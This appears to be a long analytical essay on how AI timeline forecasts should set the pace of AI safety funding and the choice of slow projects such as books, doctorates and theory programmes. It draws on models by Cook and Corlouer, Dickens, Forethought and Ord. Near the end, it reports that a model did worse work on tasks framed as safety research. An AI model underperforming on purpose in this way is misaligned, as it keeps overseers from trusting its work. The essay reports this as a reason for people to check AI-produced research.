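A funder also has to choose between work that suits early arrival and work that suits late arrival. Cotton-Barratt compared an extra hour on safety for AI that comes within 20 years with an extra hour on safety for AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now. The first of two models multiplies three ratios, for which a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates in 2015. Their median answers were:

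- Arrival within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival.
- The late problem would receive ten times as much work in total, so an extra hour on the early one would count ten times as much.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an hour on the early problem was worth about three times as much.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so raising the total work done on a problem by 1% today keeps the total 1% higher forever. An extra hour is therefore worth more on a problem that has received less work, and the researchers thought the late problem had received three times as much as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes an hour on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable as an hour on the early one.

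The estimates varied so much that combining the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives about 150. But shorter forecasts clearly strengthen the case for the early problem. If the other medians still hold, even the second model favours it once early arrival is at least a third as likely as late arrival. LEAP's experts expect AGI later than most forecasters do, but on their figures arrival in the next 20 years is still about 0.7 times as likely as arrival in the 50 years after that.

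### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer let the funder choose a new amount every year. They assumed that one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk, and can spend it on research or on influence over the people who build and regulate AI. Three equations give the yearly change in money (M), research (R) and influence (I):

M′ = r·M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^η_R · R^α_R − δ_R·R

I′ = c · x_I^η_I · I^α_I − δ_I·I

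The funder's savings grow at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence. The remaining terms describe what this spending buys:

- **η** sets how quickly the returns to spending in any one year diminish. It is 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending yields only 23% more, and 0.2 for influence.
- **α** sets whether existing work makes further work cheaper. It is 0 for research, which means no effect, and 0.3 for influence, because people who are already trusted find it easier to gain more trust.
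- **δ** is the rate at which old work loses its value. Research loses about 3% a year, while influence halves every 2.8 years.
- **c** is the effect of competition. In 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and Cook guessed that this could eventually fall to 2%.

The two-period model includes only how much the group spends in each period, but here the value of η gives the funder a strong reason to spread out its spending. Spending $100 million over ten years yields five times as much research as spending it in one year, so a funder that saves everything for a last big effort wastes most of it.

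Research and influence together make up preparedness:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ is how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits progress. Cook chose 0.3, reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it without influencing AI developers.

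The chance that things go well if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. (The original post leaves out the inverse by mistake, which would make every probability greater than 1.) The funder then chooses the schedule that maximises:

U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) dt

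The timeline distribution p(t) weights the chance of success at each date. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. No formula gives the best schedule, so a computer has to search for it and may not find it.

### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer considered three timeline distributions and three levels of difficulty. The post gives slightly different results in different places. These are from the passage that goes through all nine cases, and show the average share of savings to spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

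| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Elsewhere the post gives 6% for a hard problem with a 2040 median, and 6.5% or 9% with a 2050 median.

Each median belongs to a full probability distribution that starts in 2022. The three distributions have about 50%, 23% and 9% of their probability before 2030. That share falls by more than half from the first distribution to the second, and so does the spending rate at medium difficulty.

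The best schedule depends on how many years away the median is, so the dates in the table have to be shifted to apply today. A median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022. Eight years from now is 2034, which is Scott Alexander's median for AI that could do most knowledge work. The Metaculus median for general AI, late 2030, is fewer years away now than the median in any of the nine cases was in 2022.

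Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year. Their figure for Open Philanthropy was 2.6%, based on comparing its $80 million of AI grants in 2021 with a sixth of its $17.8 billion. That gap has probably narrowed a great deal. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, which would be only 3% of its money for AI if it had set aside more than $33 billion.

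The best schedule gave a moderate gain in most cases. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, it raised U by 39% for a 2030 median at medium difficulty, by 15% for 2040 and by 12% for 2050. These are relative gains, so a 15% improvement would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. For a hard problem with a 2050 median, the gain was less than 2%.

### Why difficulty can push either way

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if it is far off. The likely reason is the S-shaped curve, on which extra preparedness helps most in the middle, where the chance of success is 50%, and little at the flat ends. From the formula, the distance to the middle is ln((1 − Q)/Q)/l. That is about 5.5 units of preparedness for an easy problem (25% chance of success today), 22 for a medium one (10%), and 64 for a hard one (4%).

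When AGI is near, the funder can't wait for its savings to grow, and any money it holds back will probably be worthless. If the problem is easy, the funder soon passes the middle of the curve, where more preparedness adds less and less, so it keeps some money in case AGI comes later. If the problem is hard, it hasn't yet reached the steep part of the curve and each gain in preparedness still adds more than the last, so it doesn't have the same reason to stop spending.

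If AGI is far off, saving may be the only way to fund enough research to reach the point where returns rise steeply. Suppose that a problem takes 100 units of research to solve, and that a funder's savings would buy 60 units now or 120 in ten years. If the funder spends half now and half later, it gets 30 + 60 = 90 units and doesn't solve the problem by either date. If it saves everything for ten years, it can buy enough research to solve the problem, provided that AI takes longer than that to arrive. If the problem took only 40 units, the funder could solve it now and be ready for either date.

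Cook and Corlouer also found that a funder with ten times as much money should spend at a much higher rate, because it can reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while one with a tenth as much should save. The recent growth in AI safety funding is therefore a reason, separate from shorter forecasts, to spend a larger share of it each year.

#### Betting on an unlikely date

Cook and Corlouer found that people who expect AGI soon seldom do best by focusing on the possibility that it comes late, as some do because they think nothing can help if it comes soon. That focus made sense when the chance of success was tiny today but could rise steeply after a few decades of work, the discount rate was low, and influence either stayed affordable or wasn't very important. In their example, the median forecast for AGI is 2030, and the chance of success would be 0.1% if AGI arrived immediately.

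Spending fast can make sense even if the median forecast for AI is 2050, when research can't replace influence and influence is either quickly becoming more expensive or fades quickly. While a funder waits, governments and large companies may bid up the price of influence.

### How much depends on guesses

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates, after thinking about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer.

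The post, published in October 2022, assumed that $4 billion was available for AI risk, based on $32.3 billion held by donors to effective altruism. That assumption failed the next month when FTX collapsed, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, held $17 billion of the total. The model's main version assumes that savings grow smoothly and leaves out the risk of losing half of them, and that risk is a reason to spend sooner.

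At the end of November, Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random, including the return on savings, and looks for a schedule that does well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. These results come from few samples, and they are probably lower because the model allows for some spending after a late warning that AGI is close. They still exceed 3% but are well below most of the figures in the table.

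The shape of the timeline curves has the opposite effect. Cook and Corlouer used log-normal curves, which start at zero and give very little probability to the first few years, the years that matter most according to the two-period model. They acknowledged that giving those years more weight would call for faster spending at the start.

They also found, but couldn't explain, that a funder should spend faster whether each piece of research makes the next one cheaper or more expensive. They treat the second case as serial research, but it isn't quite the same as serial depth. In the model, money turns into research in the same year, however many steps the work has, so the model can't represent the eight-year theory.

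### Building capacity or using it

A second model by Cook and Corlouer more closely represents the choice between long-horizon and near-term work. The funder has a stock of resources that grow, such as skills, people, knowledge and trust. It can use some of this stock to produce direct work, such as safety measures for current AI systems. Direct work helps immediately but loses half its value in less than 18 months.

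With a 2030 median, the funder should use 5% to 10% of its capacity each year on direct work. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it should use no more than about 3% and let the rest grow. This is similar to Ord's advice in 2014 to build resources first. But the 3% limit depends on capacity growing by 40% a year at the start, much faster than the effective altruism community has grown, and by 20% in the long run. Slower growth would make waiting less attractive.

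In the model, the heaviest direct work comes after the single most likely arrival date for AI. One reader found this so odd that it seemed to count against the model. The result follows from the movement's fast growth, because waiting another year gains more than it risks as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls. Anyone who doubts that a movement can keep growing that fast has reason to doubt this result too.

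### One funder or many

The economist Philip Trammell, who has studied how patient donors should time their giving, sent the authors several pages of comments. He thought a model of this kind was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, provided that AI developers and others don't react to the spending. A donor with only part of the budget has to consider what the other donors will do. If one donor gives more this year, another may give less and save. The problem is then a game between donors, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as one adds realistic details. Trammell said he had reached different conclusions partly because he had used a simple game in his own work.

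Cook conceded the point but thought that a single funder was a good enough approximation, because the main donors all want to prevent the same catastrophe. Cook also guessed that their spending didn't change AI companies' behaviour much. The project began as a study of a much smaller field that had only about one large funder. The approximation is probably worse now that there are more large donors.

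Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. One was that the effect of an exponent depended on the unit of money. Research spending after a late warning was meant to be less productive, so the model gave it an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. This works if $100 million is written as 100, since 100^0.05 is about 1.3 and 100^0.3 is about 4. If it is written as 0.1 billion, the smaller exponent gives the larger result, 0.89 compared with 0.50. Cook replied that the main results include no spending after a warning, and that the model uses millions, where the exponents work as intended. That resolves this objection for the table above, but Cook hadn't yet worked through the others, so the direction of the results is safer to use than the percentages.

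### Research that other people pay for

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for, such as work by universities and companies. They suggested that a small amount of this research can be ignored, but that a large amount would make the funder's schedule unimportant.

The two-period model gives an idea of how the cases in between matter. If other people will do w units of research, all in the late period, the best early share becomes x = p(g + w)/(g − 1). With g at 1.5 and a 10% chance of early arrival, the share is 30% if nobody else contributes and 60% if others will do as much late research as the group's whole budget could buy by then. The share rises because other people's research will already cover late arrival well, so the group's money does more good early.

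At least one donor already reasons this way. Peter McCluskey, commenting on a more recent model of donation timing, wrote that his giving depends heavily on his expectation that others will give more as they become richer and more aware of AI.

### Dickens's simpler rules

That model, from Michael Dickens's *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), requires almost no guesses. Dickens wanted to know how fast to give away money earned at a technology company. Giving early can let the effects compound, but waiting provides better information. Dickens didn't know which mattered more, so decided to give the same amount every year until AI makes money irrelevant.

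If AI will arrive in five years, the donor should give 20% of the original fund each year. If it will take ten years, the donor should give 10% each year. A donor who thinks both equally likely can apply each rule to half the money, which means giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. In general, the share to give in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every arrival year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t.

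For two differently shaped distributions with a median of seven years, Dickens calculated that the best schedule was to give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. But the shape can matter a lot. In the two invented forecasts with a ten-year median, if "later" means year 30, the best first-year amount is 21% under the front-loaded forecast and 9% under the back-loaded one. Dickens recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, since the forecast will have changed.

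The rule ignores investment returns. A reader, OscarD, thought this was a serious omission because funds that bet on AI might return 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional returns are no reason to expect more. He assumed a return of 5% after inflation, which would barely change the answer.

An earlier model by Dickens, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, gave much lower rates. With a median forecast around 2050, spending peaked at 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. The rates were probably low mainly because money left over after AI arrived safely still had value in this model, so the funder wanted to keep some. In an earlier draft, where leftover money had no value, the funder spent much faster and in some conditions spent everything at a certain point.

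Much of the gap between 5% and 35% therefore comes from different assumptions about whether money will be useful after advanced AI arrives. In a later comment, Cook guessed that money most likely won't be useful then, and that donors should give more aggressively.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Forethought researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson take nearly the opposite view in the organization's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think donors who invest in AI could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 before or during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. AI workers could then replace the researchers who are hard to hire today. On this view, donors should spend most of their money after AGI arrives rather than treat its arrival as a deadline.

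In the two-period model, p then becomes the chance that saved money comes too late to help, for example because people have already lost control of AI. The early share is 1.11 times p if g is 10 and 1.01 times p if g is 100. A donor who sees a 5% chance of being too late should therefore spend about 5% early, and one who sees a 30% chance should spend about a third. When returns are this high, their exact size hardly affects the early share, and nearly all the disagreement is about p.

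High returns also help less when other donors own the same shares. A donor who supplies half of a field's money today could see an investment grow tenfold and still supply only a small part of the total if far richer donors have arrived by then. MacAskill and Davidson discuss this crowding out and think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that learning to give away large sums well may take years of experience, which AI labour could not speed up.

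### Researchers may need a faster schedule than funders

The models described so far treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, apart from a small discount rate in Cook and Corlouer's model. In the research note on leverage, Forethought argues that success is worth more if AI arrives later. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% better if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a very early and fast change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If both dates are equally likely and preparing for 2035 would lower the risk of takeover in that case by one percentage point, preparing for 2027 is better only if it would lower the risk in that case by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points.

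Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field could plausibly focus on AI arriving early. Large funders probably couldn't, because they would struggle to spend their money well in so short a time. An experienced researcher might therefore prepare only for early arrival while their funder plans mostly for the 2030s. Forethought calls these rough estimates.

### When safety work delays AI

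Cook and Corlouer also assumed that the funder's spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives. They thought funders could do little to delay it, especially if it was near. MIRI's campaign for an international halt depends on the opposite belief. If influence could delay AGI, the funder should spend relatively more on influence.

AI companies can change the date, because any computing power they give to safety has to come from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the model, it takes 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the best experts. Taking extra computing power for safety from capability research moves the date later, while taking it from customers leaves the date unchanged.

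Using the same 18-month example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that halving the share of computing power for capability research delays arrival by only 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is short because half the computing power still gives 71% of the speed (1/√2), and because the company's total computing power doubles every six months, so each later month of research makes up for more of the lost progress.

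Gan then limits how much service customers can lose and looks for the plan with the lowest risk. In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI if the company makes no changes. Moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it moved early than late, lowers the risk to 51%. The best plan Gan tested that could also slow capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. Leaving out the effect on arrival dates therefore matters little in this example. It would matter more if customers could lose more service, because each further cut hurts them more than the last, and slowing capability research becomes the way to reduce risk with a smaller loss.

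In Gan's model, safety work should come early even though the period lasts only 18 months, because knowledge gained in the first month lowers the risk in every later month. But Gan assumes that how fast safety researchers learn depends on their share of the company's computing power, not the amount. The company's computing power grows eightfold over the period, so if the amount mattered, the same share would support far more safety research near the end, and the company would have more reason to wait.

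## Which slow projects are still worth starting?

In the spending models, a funder can buy slightly more or less safety work each year. But someone considering writing a book or starting a doctorate has to choose a whole project, and most of its benefit may come only at the end.

The basic calculation is short. If a project would be worth V once it pays off, and its lead time is L years, its expected value is

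V × S(L)

where S(L) is the probability that transformative AI takes longer than L years to arrive. The share of the value that the project loses, 1 − S(L), is its discount for lateness.

### A five-year book

Ord did this calculation for a book in March 2026. After publishing *The Precipice*, on existential risk, he had assumed he didn't have time to write another book before advanced AI arrived. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication, and then allow at least another year for people to read it and act on it. Ord put the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at only one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He decided he had given too much weight to the risk of being late.

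Other forecasters would get different answers:

| Forecast | Chance that AI comes before the book pays off | Value the book keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 20% | 80% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | slightly over 50% | slightly under 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | between 20% and 50% | between 50% and 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | at least 35–65% | at most 35–65% |

Ord's essay divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts would arrive before January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later dates. His median was 2030, and a book begun in March 2026 would not bring benefits until early 2031.

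Erdil didn't give a five-year figure in the conversation with Patel. The probability he would assign to late 2031 should lie between the 20% he gave for the years before 2029 and the 50% he gave for 2040, although the milestones differ slightly.

The last row is an upper limit, because the forecast by Lifland and colleagues covers only the period before 2028, when a book begun in November 2026 would still need four more years. But the row also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose the book would keep 20% of its value without a slowdown and all of it with a slowdown long enough for the book to take effect. If the chance of such a slowdown is one in four, the book would keep 40% of its value on average (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 20%), twice as much as with no chance of a slowdown.

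A heavily discounted project can still be worth starting, because the alternatives may also come too late. If a one-year project keeps 60% of its value and a book keeps 20%, the book is still the better choice if it would be more than three times as valuable when finished. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

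### What counts as too late

The answer also depends on which event would make the project useless. Ord's deadline is the point at which AI could take over if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. A reader objected that these could happen years apart and that people would argue about whether each had happened. Ord agreed, but knew of no precise milestone that would serve the same purpose. The date when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, for instance, might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans, and Ord would still have to work out how that date related to the deadline for solving alignment.

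Judging slow projects against an early milestone can understate their value. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the coder's arrival were the deadline, a book about how to govern AI begun in August 2026 would keep only about a third of its value, even though it would still have some use after companies stopped needing human programmers.

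The deadline differs between projects too. Work meant to prevent a takeover has to be finished before what Zvi calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Work on unemployment may have longer. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is an even chance that AI will take ten years or more to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them.

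A project that does its good gradually also isn't much use if it finishes just before the deadline. Suppose Ord's book would do a tenth of its good in each of the ten years after it takes effect, and transformative AI would cut this short. On his forecast, the book would then keep about 60% of its value instead of 80%.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

The book is one example in Ord's longer argument about how to plan. He starts from the fact that many well-informed people from different fields have studied the question and still give very different dates. Anyone confident of a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly everyone outside it is wrong, although when two equally good judges disagree, each is right about half the time. Many of the experts are also very unsure of their own dates. Ord concludes that planners should spread their probability over a wide range of years,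 as he does.

Some experts have underestimated recent progress much more than others, which is a reason to give some forecasts more weight, but doing so still leaves a wide range. Even after the METR report, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed by a factor of two or three about the chance of superhuman AI before 2029, and each thought the other could be right.

Ord then rejects two responses to this uncertainty that he thinks are common among policymakers. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor told by experts that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely. The other is to wait until the date is clear, when only crude emergency measures may be left.

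Ord thinks planners should hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society give it far too little attention. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may give it too much, and may in effect be betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they all work on.

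Another reader of the essay disagreed with Ord about this community, saying that much of its research on problems other than alignment assumes plenty of time, and that hardly any of the reports cover how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The reader also thought the community did too much alignment research and too little to delay AI. These criticisms fit Ord's advice to hedge better than his guess about who is already hedging.

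Last, slow projects can have very large benefits if there is time for them. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. It has since gained more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that together they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. The project would have been worth starting even if its benefit were discounted by 80% or 95%. But Ord chose an organisation that succeeded, and most new organisations don't grow like that. A fair estimate has to multiply the benefit by the chance of success as well as by the chance of being in time.

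Some slow projects will therefore turn out to be wasted. Ord says he would be kicking himself if AI arrived before his book could help. But Wiblin's list of the planning mistakes Ord discussed in July 2026 includes choosing the plan that minimises regret rather than the one that does the most good.

### The world of 2035

A slow project also has to suit the world it pays off in. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the United States to have the same president and the field to have the same leading companies and main technologies. By 2035, he thinks all of these could have changed. An investment bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading companies. China will have had 13 years to learn to make its own advanced chips under American export controls, which were designed with shorter timelines in mind. It may also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main supply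 of these chips. Unemployment caused by AI may have made the public want much stronger regulation. People who warned of AI risk may have lost influence because the disaster they warned of hasn't happened.

Any one of these guesses may be wrong, but Ord's argument only requires that some large changes happen. He notes that nine years before his essay there were no large language models and no transformers, the kind of network they are built on.

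He therefore advises people planning for later dates to be more open to ideas that couldn't work today and less keen on ones that depend on today's details. They should be less ready to compromise their values to please whoever is now in power, and should avoid statements that will discredit them if AI takes a long time. They could also spend less time on daily AI news.

The same changes count against some slow projects, because a project may be ready in time but no longer relevant. Suppose a theory takes eight years to develop and its assumptions go out of date by 3% a year, the rate at which research loses value in Cook and Corlouer's model. The finished theory will be 78% as useful as the researchers hoped. On Ord's forecast, it has roughly a two in three chance of being ready before transformative AI, so its expected value is just over half of what they hoped. At 10% a year, the expected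 value is less than a third. A theory about a particular kind of network is more likely to lose value this way than one about how to check any agent's goals, or than a training programme whose graduates can change subject.

### Should early arrival count for more than its probability?

The reader who argued most fully against Ord's conclusion accepted that timelines are broad, but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. They gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, so a book that takes five years to write would keep about half its value.

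Besides objecting to lateness, the reader argued that an hour of work achieves more if AI comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater. It is also easier to design work for a world that has hardly changed, and planning for concrete, near events may protect people from some biases.

The importance of the worker shortage depends on how fast the field grows and how much work it has already done. Suppose the amount of safety work grows by 10–25% a year, as the effective altruism community has, and past work equals five years of work at today's pace. If each doubling of total work helps equally, an extra hour is worth about three to five times as much if AI arrives in two years as if it arrives in ten. If the hour is worth five times as much, a 10% chance of arrival in two years deserves as much attention as a 50% chance of arrival in ten.

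Forethought adds that the people who worry about AI risk have unusual influence today. Many of them work at or with the leading AI companies, so the companies are more likely to adopt their methods and to listen to unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems can suffer. If AI takes longer, a government may take over the main project, or the leading developers may be Chinese, and either would reduce this influence.

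But Forethought doesn't think scenarios where AI arrives early clearly deserve priority. If AI comes later, the safety community will have had more time to raise money, recruit people and work out what to do. Success may also be worth more, as Forethought's estimate for 2035 implies, though the estimate's two contributors wrote that they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day.

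Forethought's answer also depends on the problem. For preventing an AI takeover, it favours preparing for arrival in two to ten years. For making the future go better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing coups or improving public debate, it tentatively favours preparing for arrival more than ten years away, because a takeover is less likely then and the work is less likely to be wasted. The reader who favoured early arrival found this the most sympathetic counterargument, but doubted that such work deserved a large share of the effort or did more good on longer timelines.

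Work doesn't always do more good when the danger is greater, either. Zvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and says that people need more time. If he is right, the best preparation for 2027 may be to try to delay AI, and a delay would also help slow projects. A two-year delay by governments would raise the eight-year theory's chance of being ready in time from 55% to 62% on the front-loaded forecast and from 75% to 90% on the back-loaded one.

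These arguments support giving early arrival extra weight, perhaps several times its probability for an experienced researcher working on takeover risk. They don't justify ignoring later dates. Zvi, who expects rapid progress in 2027, also warns against plans that would fail if the crucial events came later.

### How long different kinds of work take

The discount is only as accurate as the lead time used to calculate it, and for many kinds of safety work the lead time is a guess. The quickest work can have an effect within months. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, and forecasters changed their dates within days of its publication.

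A training fellowship may last only a few months, but its graduates need more time to find a job and produce something useful, so one year is a reasonable minimum for the whole process. A set of tests for AI systems might also take about a year to build, and these tests go out of date quickly, as METR's time-horizon tasks did in little more than a year.

A doctorate usually takes four to six years. Ord lists it among the options that bring results only after several years, along with a big career change and rising through a large organisation. But a doctoral student can publish useful research in the second or third year, well before finishing the degree.

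New fields take longer. Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years before writing the essay, when Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance. Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of people, and many governments want their help. Some of its work must have been useful long before that, but somebody had to start the field well before governments wanted its help.

The length of a theory programme is the hardest to predict. MIRI gave up its 2017 project after about three years, so nobody knows how long the work would have taken or whether it could have succeeded. The eight years in the running example are an assumption.

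The table shows how much of its value each kind of project would keep if it started at the end of 2026. The lead times for the first two rows and the doctorate are round figures. The percentages assume that the probability of arrival rises steadily between the dates Ord and Alexander gave.

| Project | Lead time | Value kept on Ord's forecast | Value kept on Alexander's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
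| Training fellowship | 1 year | over 90% | 75% |
| Set of tests for AI systems | 1 year | over 90% | 75% |
| Book | 5 years | 80% | 61% |
| Doctorate | 6 years | 76% | 57% |
| Theory programme | 8 years | 67% | 50% |
| New research field | 10 years | 59% | 45% |

On either forecast, a ten-year project keeps about three quarters as much of its value as a five-year one. The choice between a book and a new field should therefore depend more on how much good each would do, and how likely it is to succeed, than on the extra five years. That changes if the forecasts for 2027 are right, because then most of the projects in the table will probably come too late.

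### What it costs to start later

Doing the urgent work first and starting the slow work only if AI still hasn't arrived seems sensible if the slow work can wait, but Forethought warns that delaying some of it has drawbacks. Forethought accepts part of the argument for this order, because research aimed at early arrival builds a community that can move on to other problems. The reader who favoured early arrival likewise thought that such work usually stays useful on longer timelines.

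How much a late start delays a project's completion depends on its serial depth, which is the time needed for its longest chain of dependent steps. If a project needs W person-years of work and its longest chain takes at least D years, n people will need at least D or W/n years, whichever is larger. For example, three people need eight years to do 24 person-years of work. If the longest chain takes one year, 24 people could finish the project in a year, so the field could start seven years later and still finish on the same date, provided that it can find 24 qualified people at short notice. If the longest chain takes eight years, adding people doesn't help, and each year's delay in starting postpones completion by a year.

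A one-year delay lowers the chance of being ready by exactly the probability that AI arrives in the year after the original finish date. For the eight-year theory, that is the probability for year 9:

| Start of the eight-year theory | Ready in time, front-loaded forecast | Ready in time, back-loaded forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 55% | 75% |
| After one year | 52% | 63% |
| After two years | 50% | 50% |

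If the group waits two years, the theory loses a third of its value on the back-loaded forecast but only a tenth on the front-loaded one. People who expect AI in about ten years therefore have the most to lose by putting off slow work, although they may feel the least hurry. Waiting matters less on the front-loaded forecast because most of the danger to the theory comes in the first few years, when it wouldn't be ready whichever start date the group chose.

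Serial work can also lose progress when people leave it. If the only person who understands step three moves to an urgent project, the next person may have to repeat it. Keeping a small team on the chain of steps that determines the finish date, and moving everyone else to urgent work, can limit this loss. If the theory's steps really can't be shared, the ten researchers could leave two people on it and lose little time.

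### Leaving slow research to AI

A more radical proposal is to skip slow research because AI will soon do it much faster. If AI can do research at ten times human speed, it would finish the eight-year theory in less than ten months, and people who had spent the years before then working on it would have saved very little time.

AI sped up research in 2026, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The main evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic. According to Zvi, METR also found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the evidence alarming, said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

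Estimates for programming vary more. The August forecast update cites a METR study in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. That is probably too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The update also cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as fast on average, which is probably too high because employees tend to overestimate the effect.

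AI may already be good at choosing which ideas to pursue. The August update reports early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 chose about as well as human experts on tasks whose answers a program could check. Much long-horizon safety research has no such answers. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof, but the check doesn't show whether the theorem is about the right thing. Halstead thinks that poor reasoning habits and bad alignment could even become the main obstacle to automating programming, and they would be a bigger obstacle to automating alignment research.

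People would also have to trust the AI to do its best. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work when researchers presented a task as safety research. A field that leaves its slow research to AI therefore needs people who know the subject well enough to judge the results and notice when this happens.

AI that speeds up safety research will probably also speed up the development of stronger AI, so time may be short. Erdil described a scenario in which AI improves itself without any extra computing power and makes ten years of progress in six months. He thinks this is unlikely in the next three years, but Kokotajlo doesn't. Working at ten times human speed, AI would need almost ten months to develop a theory that would take people eight years. If people had already done the first three years of work, AI could finish the rest in six months. Those three years would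 save AI less than four months, but that could decide whether the theory is ready in time.

Some steps won't go ten times faster, such as those that need long experiments or a large training run. If one of the five remaining years consists of such steps, the AI will need about 17 months. Halstead suspects that real AI development has similar hidden bottlenecks, and gives a 25% chance that they will make the move from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the best experts take at least six months. Such bottlenecks would give safety researchers more time, but only if they slowed AI development more than safety research.

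Forethought expects that if AI arrives later, progress afterwards will be slower, leaving a longer period in which AI labour is useful. During that period, a funder could hire as many equally skilled AI researchers as it could pay for, without having to search for them. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects little time to use these researchers before superintelligence. Leaving slow research to AI therefore helps least on short timelines, when people also have the least time to do it themselves.

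Safety researchers also may not get the AI labour, because they will have to compete for computing power with the teams that build stronger models. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the share it was promised.

The proposal is strongest for research with many parallel steps and results that are easy to check. For deep theory, it makes sense for people to do the early steps, write down what they have tried and find ways to test an answer, so that AI can take over from there. Hobbhahn's idea of preparing a hundred research proposals for AI is a version of this that takes less effort. People who do this early work will also be better prepared to spot a bad answer.

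AI can do much less to speed up work that depends on people's careers and relationships. Forethought gives the example of supporting politicians who run for state or junior national office, because some will later reach more powerful positions. Another is helping to build a community of AI safety researchers in China, which will probably take a long time and will matter more if AI arrives late. AI might write a candidate's speeches or translate a Chinese paper in seconds, but the candidate still has to wait for the next election, and researchers in rival countries still need years to build trust.

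## How should a schedule be revised when the forecast will change again?

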